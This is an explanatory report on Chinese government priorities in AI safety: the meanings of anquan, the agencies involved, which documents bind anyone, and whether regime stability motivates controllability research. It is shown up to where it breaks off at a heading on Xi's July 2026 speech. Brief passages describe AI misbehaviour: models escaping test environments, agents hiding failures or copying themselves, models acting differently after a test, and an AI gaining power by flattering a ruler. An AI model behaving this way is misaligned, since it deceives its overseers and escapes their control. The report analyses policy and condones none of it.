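# What is publicly known about the Chinese government's priorities and spending on AI safety and alignment research

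## Who makes AI policy in China and what its terms mean

China and the United States are the two main developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In China the Communist Party directs the government, and the two together, often called the party-state, write the rules for AI, fund research on it and push companies and officials to use it. Whether the party-state also wants AI to be safe depends on the kind of safety meant, since the Chinese word covers several. It is also hard for outsiders to tell, because China's leaders deliberate in private. Their ministries, standards committees, think tanks and newspapers publish a great deal, but much of it is not binding.

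### One word, four concerns

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean safety, which is protection against accidents, or security, which is protection against people who intend harm, so English translators have to choose between them. In 2025 China's standards authorities issued a national standard for generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators. The drafters gave it the English title "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service." Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the title as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). The translator chose "safety" on the grounds that the drafters mainly had accidents and unforeseen problems in mind, not sabotage.

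The first title suggests a document about hackers, and the second suggests something closer to crash testing. The standard's list of 31 risks begins with violation of "core socialist values," which a reader wouldn't guess from either title.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has itself used both "security" and "safety" in English. It gave the standard's forerunner the English title *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), and later that year published an *AI Safety Governance Framework*. When the committee set up a working group on AI *anquan* in 2026, SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), a report from a European project that follows Chinese standards work, called it a group on AI security, while the newsletter AI Safety in China called it the AI Safety Working Group. How often "safety" appears in English accounts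 of Chinese policy therefore depends partly on translators' habits.

Officials use the word "safety" for at least four concerns. Content control, which requires AI output to follow the Party's political and social rules, has shaped regulation the most. The 2025 standard calls for developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and Party language. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, tests whether a model identifies advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power.

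Cybersecurity is the protection of networks and data from attack, including attacks that AI makes easier. In 2023 the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, warned about AI such as ChatGPT and listed mostly cybersecurity dangers: data leaks, cyberattacks and data manipulation, as Vanessa Cai reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

"Safety" can also mean product reliability. Chinese authorities began building a "safety benchmark" for large models in July 2026. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Richard Chen (2026) singled out the problems of data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact).

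The remaining concern, which many Western researchers call "AI safety", covers loss of control and catastrophic misuse. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human command and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Catastrophic misuse includes using AI to help make biological weapons. Alignment research addresses loss of control by trying to make a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend, and controllability research does so by trying to keep the system under human command through oversight, intervention and shutdown. Official policy also covers loss of control. Three Chinese agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, in May 2026, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

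"Controllable" is also ambiguous. Chinese leaders have long called for AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable." In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) judged from context that they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology, not the technical safety of the systems.

At a press conference on September 1, 2026, Wang Lihong, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), warned of all four concerns: unreliable outputs, frontier models that had escaped their test environments and reached real outside systems, agents that attackers could hijack, and illegal or harmful content. The list, as reported in Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, also included "technological hegemony," meaning foreign export controls and foreign test reports that discredit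 Chinese models.

Benchmarks show the same mixture. FlagEval, a testing platform from the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), has a category called "Safety and values." A model can do badly in this category by helping with a cyberattack or by producing text that "maliciously slanders the CCP," according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes. The label AI *anquan* alone therefore doesn't show whether money is going to political filtering or to research on keeping models under human control.

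### The institutions and their interests

Formally, some of the bodies that make AI policy belong to the state and others to the Party. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan's 2026 guide to the bureaucracy, explains that real political power lies with the Party, through direct reporting lines or Party committees inside state organizations. Sheehan cautions that outsiders understand the turf wars poorly and that any map of the bureaucracy is partly informed speculation.

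The Politburo, some two dozen senior Party leaders under Xi Jinping, sets the political direction. It has to weigh economic growth, national power and the Party's hold on the country, and AI affects all three. Below it, the State Council, the government's executive, issues the major development plans. Its "AI+" plan of August 2025, translated in CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, promotes the use of AI in virtually every industry through 2035. Lower-level ministries and agencies almost always write the detailed rules.

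The CAC is the most important of these for safety. It regulates the internet, data and AI, and has led in writing and enforcing binding AI rules. It also serves as the office of a Party commission under Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Its director is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026). For years the CAC put content control first, as its Party ties would suggest. Sheehan finds that since about 2024 the CAC and the bodies under it have also taken up psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the risks of AI agents.

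TC260 does much of the technical work behind the CAC's policies. A meeting agenda from SESEC (2026) shows that a CAC deputy director, Wang Jingtao, chairs it. Zhou Bowen, a scientist, heads the new working group on AI. He directs the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and has spoken publicly about loss of control over AI. The group's 89 member organizations include the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

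The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) wants AI to work in factories and products. It co-signs the CAC's rules and sometimes leads. For example, it led nine other institutions in issuing measures on AI ethics review in April 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests AI models and manages an industry alliance. Companies have a commercial reason to take part in the tests, because a good score helps sell a product.

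The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, now coordinates AI policy across ministries, though no public document sets out this role. Sheehan dates the role to the period after ChatGPT's debut, when the gap with the United States alarmed China's leaders and they reconsidered how to balance controlling technology companies with encouraging them.

Research money comes largely from other bodies. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) advises the leadership on where science is heading and funds major national projects. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), the main public funder of basic research, has some grant programs relevant to AI safety, though its mandate is much broader.

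The Ministry of State Security approaches AI from a counterintelligence perspective. According to Greitens (2025), the ministry's visibility and apparent political influence have grown under Xi. In a September 2026 article, summarized in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that hostile forces use generative AI to spread political rumors, threatening China's "political, institutional and ideological security." Chen also called for a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning of them.

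The foreign ministry speaks for China on AI abroad, and its arms control department coordinates this work. The Asia Society finds that the ministry lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the agencies that run AI policy at home. The ministry also does not control all of China's AI talks with other governments. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round of the new US–China dialogue on AI, in September 2026, took place within trade talks and that the commerce ministry announced it.

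Local governments mostly want to build their own AI industries. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) finds that Beijing and several provinces have included artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, in local initiatives since 2020. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI," so some of these plans may be less ambitious than they look in English. Cities also pay for safety work. Beijing's government funds BAAI together with MOST, and by late 2024 both Beijing and Shanghai had set up bodies with "AI safety" in their names.

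According to the Asia Society's analysis, China has no single body that both specializes in evaluating the risks of frontier models and has authority over the other agencies. As a result, a statement from one Chinese agency is weak evidence of what the others will do. The United States also lacks such a body.

### Which documents bind anyone

The documents these bodies publish differ enormously in force. From most to least authoritative, the order is roughly this:

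| Kind of document | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Party decisions and leaders' speeches | Central Committee, Politburo, Xi Jinping | Officials, politically; companies only once an agency writes a rule |
| Laws | National People's Congress and its Standing Committee | Everyone within their scope |
| Administrative regulations | State Council | Everyone within their scope |
| Departmental rules | CAC and ministries, often jointly | The companies and services they cover |
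| Mandatory national standards | State standards authorities | Everyone making or offering the product |
| Recommended national standards | State standards authorities | Nobody directly, though regulators can rely on them |
| Frameworks and practice guides | TC260 and similar bodies | Nobody |
| Think-tank reports | CAICT and others | Nobody |
| Expert essays and model laws | Scholars | Nobody |
| State-media commentary | Newspapers and broadcasters | Nobody |

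The highest-level documents have the most authority but the least detail. Politburo "collective study sessions," at which an expert lectures the leadership, can signal what the leaders consider important, as CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in its translations. The sessions place no binding obligations on companies. Officials generally treat articles in the Party journal *Qiushi* as political guidance, according to Table.Media's *National security* (2026), so these articles carry much more weight than ordinary press commentary.

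China has no general AI law. The legislature put the subject on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that directs the state to support innovation and strengthen risk prevention and supervision, but sets no detailed obligations for companies.

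Those obligations come mainly from departmental rules. A text with "measures" or "provisions" in its title may be either a departmental rule or a State Council regulation (Library of Congress, 2014), so a reader has to check who issued it. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists the 2025 measures on labeling AI-generated content as jointly issued by the CAC and three other agencies, so they are departmental rules, which are also binding.

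The formal ranking is most misleading for standards. Companies must follow mandatory national standards, while the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. The 2025 generative AI standard is recommended, but its drafters wrote it to support the CAC's filing and testing of AI services. The China Media Project reports that a company must file its model with the CAC and meet the agency's standards before it can legally launch the model. In practice, the recommended standard works much like an entry requirement, although CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry. A mandatory standard on the safety of AI agents is being drafted.

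TC260's frameworks are voluntary but still matter. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses their yearly updates to keep its influence over the field without issuing new binding law. The latest, version 3.0, dates from September 14, 2026, according to zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of official documents. However, language in these voluntary documents can be dropped from more authoritative ones. TC260's technical document of February 2024 encouraged companies to consider long-term risks such as deception and self-improvement by AI, but the first draft of the more authoritative national standard, three months later, left this out.

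Expert texts are easy to find in translation, and readers can easily overestimate their importance. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), for example, has chapters and articles like a statute, but a research group wrote it and it has no legal force. According to Geopolitechs, much of the academic debate has little influence on policy.

### How extreme risk entered elite discussion, 2022–2024

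Chinese scientists were discussing extreme AI risk before it became a political issue. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the concern to a small group of Chinese researchers in the late 2010s. In 2021 Gao Wen, the director of a major state-backed AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities, which argued that the default result would be catastrophic without sufficient countermeasures. As of 2024, Gao was the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. In September 2021 an expert committee under MOST also listed human control of AI among its ethical norms. But when the CAC issued China's first AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, it was concerned with online content, and extreme risk remained a marginal issue.

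The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 led to open discussion of the subject. In June 2023 BAAI devoted a full day of its annual conference to frontier AI safety, with prominent Chinese and Western scientists on the program. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner and perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China, spoke about the danger more often and more urgently. That October he joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in a public statement. Government-linked institutions also began to write about the subject. In a November 2023 paper, CAICT discussed humans losing control of AI systems, alongside sexist stereotypes and cyberattacks. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit that month, and China sent a vice-minister of science who had been an AI researcher.

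The subject reached a top-level Party document in July 2024, when the Central Committee's decision from its Third Plenum called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence." The Party has often used Third Plenums to announce major reforms, and this decision contains some 300 reform measures, due by 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*. The China Media Project (2024) read the call for oversight as a sign that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda, but noted that the document gave few specifics. The word for "safety" in the passage is again *anquan*, and it is unclear from the wording which of the four concerns the Central Committee had in mind. TC260 partly clarified this in September, when it included loss of control in its first AI safety framework. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy competed through the late summer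 and fall over who would control a Chinese AI safety institute, and that the government settled on an association of existing institutions instead.

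## The argument that regime stability motivates research on controlling AI

Some Western writers and businesspeople argue that the Chinese party-state has its own reasons to fear loss of control, whatever it thinks of foreign warnings. A party that intends to stay in power, they reason, will not want machines that it can't command. If they are right, China might fund controllability research even while its relations with the United States are bad. Written out as premises, the argument is:

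1. The Party puts its own political security first.
2. AI that nobody commands, or that the Party's opponents command, threatens that security.
3. Preventing this takes technical research.
4. The Party therefore has a strong reason of its own to fund that research.

### Who has made the argument

Elon Musk made this argument to senior leaders in Beijing in May 2023, warning that a digital superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could usurp the Party's power, as Butts reported in *Elon Musk says China is 'on team humanity'*. "No government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence," Musk said that July, according to NBC San Diego. He added that the idea had seemed to resonate.

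The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns against building superintelligence, gave the plainest version of this argument in CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024). He said that even if the United States didn't exist, the Chinese government would have an incentive not to build AGI, because it wants to stay in control. He concludes that China should abstain from building AGI, which is different from funding research on how to control it. Tegmark also said that some of the officials Musk met "hadn't thought about that." If so, the incentive had little influence on them until a visitor pointed it out.

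Tegmark added that China produced its first AI regulations within a month of Musk's warning. This is weak evidence that the warning had any effect. China's rules on generative AI date from July 13, at least six weeks after the visit, and the CAC had published a draft in April. They were also not China's first AI regulations. The July rules would have done little to address a new fear of superintelligence. They require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion, as Wang (2026) notes in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*.

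The historian Yuval Noah Harari describes how an AI might unseat an autocrat. In a passage from his book *Nexus*, reproduced by Newwz Space, he calls dictators probably the weakest spot in humanity's defenses, because an AI could gain power by ingratiating itself with one paranoid ruler, without having to break out of a laboratory. Harari has said that such a takeover is easier in an authoritarian regime than in a democracy, and that the only thing missing is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top. Deccan Herald's review of the book, *Will AI shape our political future*, warns that a surveillance system powerful enough to crush all resistance might sometimes act against the autocrat who ordered it.

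Harari's scenario supports the premise that AI the Party doesn't control threatens its rule. It gives less support to the conclusion that this threat motivates research on controlling AI, because the dictator in the scenario loses power by trusting an AI, and a ruler who trusts an AI has little reason to fund research into whether it is trustworthy.

Officials other than Xi would also need persuading. Henry Kissinger warned Xi about catastrophic AI risks in July 2023, and a year later The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) described China's elite as split over AI. Even if the Party has a reason to support research on controlling AI, the officials who hold the budget may disagree about what that reason is.

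### Political security and the threats to it

The premise that the Party puts its political security first is well supported. China's constitution rules out any challenge to the Party's monopoly on power, as The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* notes. The security strategy for the current five-year plan ranks political security above all other security domains and includes AI among ten newly designated domains, according to China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan*.

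That ranking covers kinds of security, however, and does not place security above economic growth. In *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (2026), the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called coordinating development and security a major principle of Party rule. In his September 2026 essay on AI, which Cowhig (2026) translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen described innovation as the primary driving force and security as the baseline requirement. A government can meet a baseline requirement and spend the rest of its money elsewhere.

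Officials have written a good deal about opponents' use of AI. Besides the political rumors that he blamed on hostile forces, Chen warned of foreign intelligence agencies that use AI to collect state data and trade secrets, and of AI that finds software flaws and writes programs to exploit them. According to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), Chen sees AI risk mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. His earlier essay, from April, had a similar emphasis. The six categories of threat to China that it named, according to Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026), all involve human adversaries: foreign-backed subversion, hegemonic coercion, separatism, terrorism, espionage and the great-power technology contest.

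Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, reads the September essay a little differently. She said on the Trivium China Podcast that Chen did address some of the existential risks.

Evidence that officials worry about AI that no one controls is harder to interpret. Chinese literature has no established definition of "loss of control," according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) from CISS, an international security center at Tsinghua University. Writers generally treat the term as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on how they define control. A propaganda official might apply it to a chatbot that repeats forbidden slogans and an engineer to an agent that resists shutdown, so an official who warns of loss of control could mean either.

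### Control of what?

The premise that prevention requires technical research also depends on what "control" means. The state can control what a model says, what companies and users do with it, or how the model itself behaves. The Party has long experience with the first two. Developers control output by excluding politically sensitive data from training and filtering what the model produces. The state controls companies and users through registration, inspections, penalties and bans.

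The case of OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, shows the limits of bans. The software became a craze in China until some users lost sensitive data and regulators grew worried about hackers, data leaks and agents that could take over whole devices. According to *Technological trade-offs*, the authorities banned it in banks and other sensitive sectors, and the craze faded almost at once. The ban restored regulators' control over users but did not make the software follow instructions more reliably.

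A state can succeed at both of these and still fail to control how a model behaves. A company might file its model with the CAC and satisfy its Party committee, and the model might correctly answer every test question on political topics such as Taiwan. The same model, running as an agent inside a power company's network, could still pursue a badly specified goal, hide a failure from its operators or copy itself to another machine, and the political test would not reveal this.

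Alignment research also does little to protect against AI that opponents control. A foreign model that writes propaganda or hacks a ministry is already aligned, in the sense that it does what its users want. The natural defenses against it are censorship, counterintelligence and software patches. The case for alignment or controllability research therefore rests almost entirely on the threat from AI that nobody controls, which officials have described less clearly.

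Even against that threat, the Party could choose Tegmark's alternative of not building it. Research becomes necessary only if the leaders want very powerful AI and also doubt that it will obey them. The "AI+" plan is strong evidence that they want powerful AI, but it is much harder to establish whether they doubt its obedience.

### What concern for stability has bought so far

The best measurements of how political stability affects Chinese spending on AI come from research on facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tests whether local unrest leads police to buy this technology and whether the purchases then reduce unrest.

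They began with 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, from a database that extracts events from news reports. They then searched nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies. Their main equation was:

AI(i, t+1) = β × Unrest(i, t) + α(t) + γ(i) + δ(t) × X(i) + ε(i, t)

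Here AI(i, t+1) is the amount of facial-recognition AI that public security bodies in prefecture i (the level of government below a province) bought in the quarter after the unrest. The term γ(i) removes lasting differences between prefectures, and α(t) removes changes that affected the whole country in a given quarter. X(i) covers local conditions such as GDP, population and government revenue, whose effects may change over time, and ε(i, t) is the unexplained remainder. The main coefficient, β, measures the link between unrest and later purchases.

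Beraja and colleagues estimated that when unrest rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

Something else, such as a local economic slump, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, the researchers used only the unrest that could be predicted from local weather, which affects, more or less by chance, whether a protest forms in a given city when people are protesting elsewhere in China. This gave larger estimates, of 0.35 to 0.38.

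They also found that the technology reduced unrest. Weather that favored unrest led to less of it in places where the police already had more facial-recognition AI. A stock of this AI one standard deviation larger cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and a larger combined stock of AI and surveillance cameras cut it by at least half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect. These results are less certain than the first set because the reduction by a quarter is statistically significant only at the 10% level in two of four versions of the calculation, and because the police did not acquire their AI at random.

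The contracts also helped the companies. Within two years of its first police contract in a prefecture with high unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, some of them for commercial customers. Companies became three times as likely to begin exporting. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI. Weber (2025) likewise argues in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that surveillance AI can reduce the need for police officers but that people remain inventive and unpredictable, especially when officials blunder.

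This is good evidence that Chinese officials spend money on AI to keep order, but not that they spend on alignment for the same reason. The police were buying a surveillance tool and needed it to recognize faces accurately. The purchases did not involve the question of whether a more general system would pursue its operators' goals.

The main analysis also leaves out contracts that central and provincial governments signed, so it reflects the motives of local officials who had just faced a protest, whereas money for basic research comes largely from central bodies. A police chief can see within months whether a camera system is helping, but research on controlling future AI may not produce benefits for years, and its success would not be visible.

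The results could even be a reason for less caution. Police contracts made the AI companies more productive, and the companies' products helped suppress unrest, so a government with that experience has a reason to want more capable AI sooner.

### From political obedience to alignment

Chinese developers have a lot of practice controlling their models. The 2025 generative AI standard calls for them to filter training data, standardize how workers label it, and "red-team" their models (try to provoke bad answers before users do). Alignment researchers use all three methods. A team that can remove banned political texts from a training set could use similar tools to remove instructions for making a pathogen, and testers who look for subversive answers could learn to look for dangerous ones. Developers have therefore already done some of the work of building a safety workforce.

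The results of this practice are uneven. The China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programs. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu gave stock answers about government policy and recommended no programs. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some and also praised the government's own efforts. If developers can't get uniform behavior on a subject the state cares about this much, they are unlikely to get it easily on subjects where nobody has written down the correct answer.

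Political training can also have effects that nobody seems to have planned. Wang describes a chatbot in Uganda whose developers adapted a Qwen model to local languages. It repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China, but it also softened criticism of Uganda's government. The original model may have learned something close to deference toward governments in general, not just a list of Chinese taboos, though one chatbot isn't enough evidence to be sure. Wang also reports that some companies tried to remove pro-Party bias from a DeepSeek model and sometimes failed. An alignment researcher might be encouraged that training can survive later changes, but worried that this can happen even when the new owner doesn't want it to.

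The larger difficulty is that alignment research has to deal with behavior the overseer can't easily recognize, whereas a censor can recognize a forbidden sentence. A model might hide a flaw in a long piece of code, for example, or stop behaving well when it detects that a test is over. Better filters do not solve these problems, and training a model to evade questions or assert official falsehoods might make them worse, because overseers need the model to report honestly on what it has done.

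### Safe for whom?

The definition of alignment does not require the developers' or users' goals to be good. If the Party funded alignment research and it succeeded, an AI fully aligned with the Party would not seize power for itself, which would benefit everyone. But it would also make the Party much harder to resist. The China Media Project points out that one recognized category of catastrophic AI risk is AI that helps authoritarian regimes manipulate information and shape public opinion.

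*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a forum post by an effective altruist, is more optimistic than most on this point. It suggests that a party that no longer feared overthrow might relax its everyday repression, and that average welfare could be fairly high. But it concedes that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed control even when secure, and expects such a future to lose most of the value that continued moral progress could bring. On alignment, the post argues that central control could reduce racing among Chinese companies and leave more time for safety work, but that a narrow Chinese lead would probably push both countries to race recklessly, and it expects the second effect to be stronger.

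"Aligned with the Party" also leaves unclear whom in the Party an AI would obey. A system that obeyed only the top leader would free him from relying on the generals, police and officials who now have to carry out his orders, and those people might consider it a threat to their own security. The argument from regime stability treats the Party as having a single interest, but its leaders' interests might differ on whom a very powerful AI should obey.

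### Incentives that pull the other way

Economic growth is the most obvious competing priority, because the Party relies on rising living standards for much of its legitimacy. Chinese experts tend to think of AI as "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon," according to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC elites voice AI skepticism* reports that provinces have invested in AI so quickly that they have duplicated one another's projects, and that a prominent economist has warned of overcapacity.

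Nuclear power needs a great deal of safety engineering, and CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, makes a similar case for AI. It argues that industry can grow sustainably only if a "safety core" sits inside the "development flywheel." The ban on OpenClaw in banks also shows that regulators will slow a popular product when it worries them. But these points mostly support work that makes current products dependable, since a factory owner has little use for research on systems that don't exist yet.

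Rivalry with the United States gives both governments a reason not to slow down. When Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for AI companies to pace their progress, both Beijing and Washington rejected the idea. Schaefer thinks China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. In his forum post *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark replies that the contest is a "suicide race" in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes, because humanity is closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

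A government can fund safety research without accepting Tegmark's view, though. Rivalry is a strong argument against pausing, but a military that is competing hard still wants weapons it can control. Rivalry does make it harder to spare the best researchers and chips for safety research, since they could be used to build more capable models instead.

China could also rely on safety research done elsewhere. Western laboratories publish many of their safety methods, and the United States might deliberately share more. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares the situation to the Cold War, when Washington cooperated with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, devices that help prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Washington cooperated because safer Soviet weapons made the United States safer too. If Beijing expects similar help with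 AI, it could avoid paying for the research itself.

Waiting has drawbacks for the Party. Chen's essay calls for self-reliance in AI, and a security minister would presumably dislike depending on an adversary for the technique that keeps China's most powerful systems under the Party's control. Foreign laboratories may also withhold their best methods, or publish methods that don't work well on Chinese models. China would also need a research community of some size to understand and apply foreign research.

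The last problem is that leaders can respond only to dangers they hear about, and officials and companies that expect punishment for an accident have a reason to conceal it. Schaefer thinks Beijing would probably respond to a major AI security incident as it did to COVID-19, by closing itself off instead of sharing what had happened.

Officials can keep problems secret from foreigners and still report them candidly within the government, and the central government has an interest in learning what its subordinates are hiding. Beraja and colleagues mention research suggesting that press reports of local unrest help the central government for this reason. AI incidents may be easier to hide than protests, however, because a laboratory that loses track of an AI agent for a few hours can choose not to report it.

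### Rival explanations and what each predicts

Regime stability is only one explanation for China's actions on AI safety. Another is that people in the system sincerely fear catastrophe. Chinese scientists' early concern fits this explanation. So does an account in Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, in which a Chinese participant in expert talks with Americans says that many on both sides share similar fears. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) also found a darker tone in Xi's remarks that July.

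Fear of foreign cyber capability would explain different facts, such as how China's state media covered Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. They were skeptical at first and then described its capacity for cyberattack as unprecedented. A government with that fear would want strong defenses and strong models of its own, but might never consider whether those models share its goals.

China may also talk about safety to help its international standing. Wang sees China's proposals for global AI governance as part of an effort to shape international norms in the Party's favor. DigiChina's *Forum* described the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai as a crucial place for Beijing to pitch an alternative model of AI development.

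The most mundane explanation is that China wants products that work. Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a security conference that the AI race is a marathon and the country that applies the technology most widely will win. He said the public won't dare to use AI without knowing how safe it is, and power companies and banks won't adopt it without knowing what losses its mistakes could cause and who would be liable. Ma (2026) reported the speech in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*, an article on the new dangers of generative AI.

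Several of these motives could operate at once, in different agencies or in the same official. Speeches are weak evidence of which motives are present, because a warning that AI must stay under human control would fit almost all of them. Spending and openness about accidents should be better evidence, because both require some sacrifice. The predictions below are inferences from each motive.

| Explanation | Speeches | Rules | Money | Openness about incidents |
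|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime stability | Stress political security and hostile forces; treat uncommanded AI as a threat to Party authority | Content control, registration, monitoring and state power to shut systems down | Surveillance and filtering first; controllability research if leaders doubt that rules are enough | Reports go up to the leadership and rarely reach the public |
| Sincere concern about catastrophe | Give similar warnings at home and abroad, with technical detail | Tests for dangerous abilities before release, even for leading Chinese companies | Alignment and controllability research with no immediate commercial use | China shares technical lessons, even with rivals and even when they are embarrassing |
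| Fear of foreign cyber capability | Grow more urgent after foreign models show new hacking skills | Protection of networks and limits on risky software in sensitive sectors | Cyber defense, flaw-finding and domestic substitutes for foreign technology | Officials publicize foreign attacks and conceal China's own weak points |
| International standing | Put more weight on safety abroad than at home, especially around summits | Voluntary frameworks and pledges, with little enforcement | Conferences, foreign-facing institutes and training for other countries | Officials promise to share information but withhold embarrassing cases |
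| Product reliability | Stress trust, adoption and quality | Technical standards, product testing and liability | Benchmarks and work on errors and hallucinations, with companies paying part | Regulators collect fault reports; companies resist publishing them |

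## What Chinese leaders and diplomats say about AI risk

For several years, China's leaders reserved their strongest statements about AI risk for foreign audiences, as would be expected if they mainly wanted international standing. China's ambassador to the United Nations spoke of AI risks "beyond human control" in July 2023, but Xi Jinping's first known warning about loss of control over AI in particular came three years later. In between, leaders slowly became more specific about safety when speaking at home, though they still rarely explain which dangers they have in mind.

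### What the leadership has told its own officials

In July 2024, the Third Plenum called for AI oversight systems but did not specify what they should detect. Xi said somewhat more on April 25, 2025, at the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. He said AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with unprecedented opportunities, and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

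Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organization, writes in issue 20 of its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that the government had not previously applied the phrase about unprecedented risks to AI. Concordia AI also considers the passage on monitoring, warning and response one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to then.

The published summary of the Politburo session does not mention generative AI or AGI. On development, Xi wanted breakthroughs in chips and basic software, and he promised support through tax incentives, government procurement and financing. On safety, he asked for laws, ethical guidelines and monitoring systems. Concordia AI's account of the session mentions no funding for safety research.

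The Politburo may have discussed more than this, because outsiders see only summaries of study sessions, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, points out in DigiChina's forum on the 2026 World AI Conference. The lecturer in April 2025 was Zheng Nanning, an expert on computer vision who had rarely talked about large models in public. Three months later, at the 2025 conference in Shanghai, Zheng warned that AI that directs its own training might develop beyond what people can predict or control. Safety and governance took up one slide of his talk, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). It is unclear whether the Politburo had heard the same warning.

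In October 2025 the Central Committee issued its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. They call for stronger AI governance and for better laws, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines, almost exactly the list Xi had given the Politburo. The list includes kinds of rules but not the dangers they should prevent. A separate passage, on national security, places AI beside fields such as biology, space and the deep sea.

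Ten days before the April 2025 study session, Chen Yixin, the state security minister, discussed AI in a long *Qiushi* essay that ranged from terrorism to Taiwan. AI was the only technology he named in a paragraph on technological change. He wrote that AI and other new technologies could reshape civilization, the global distribution of power and how societies govern themselves. He wanted better risk assessment to keep technology "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable." Concordia AI reads this slogan as a hint of concern about loss of control. That reading seems generous, since Sheehan judged that Chinese leaders had long used the same words to mean sovereign control over the technology.

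Lu Chuanying, an international relations specialist at Tongji University, was blunter than the minister. In February 2025 Lu argued in a magazine run by the *People's Daily* that the national security agenda should include existential risks from AI, meaning risks to humanity's survival.

In January 2026 Xi raised loss of control at another Politburo study session. According to Arcesati, Xi was discussing future technologies in general, so the remark is weak evidence of how he ranked AI among them. TC260's technical experts had already applied the term "loss of control" to AI in 2024.

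### Xi's speech of July 2026

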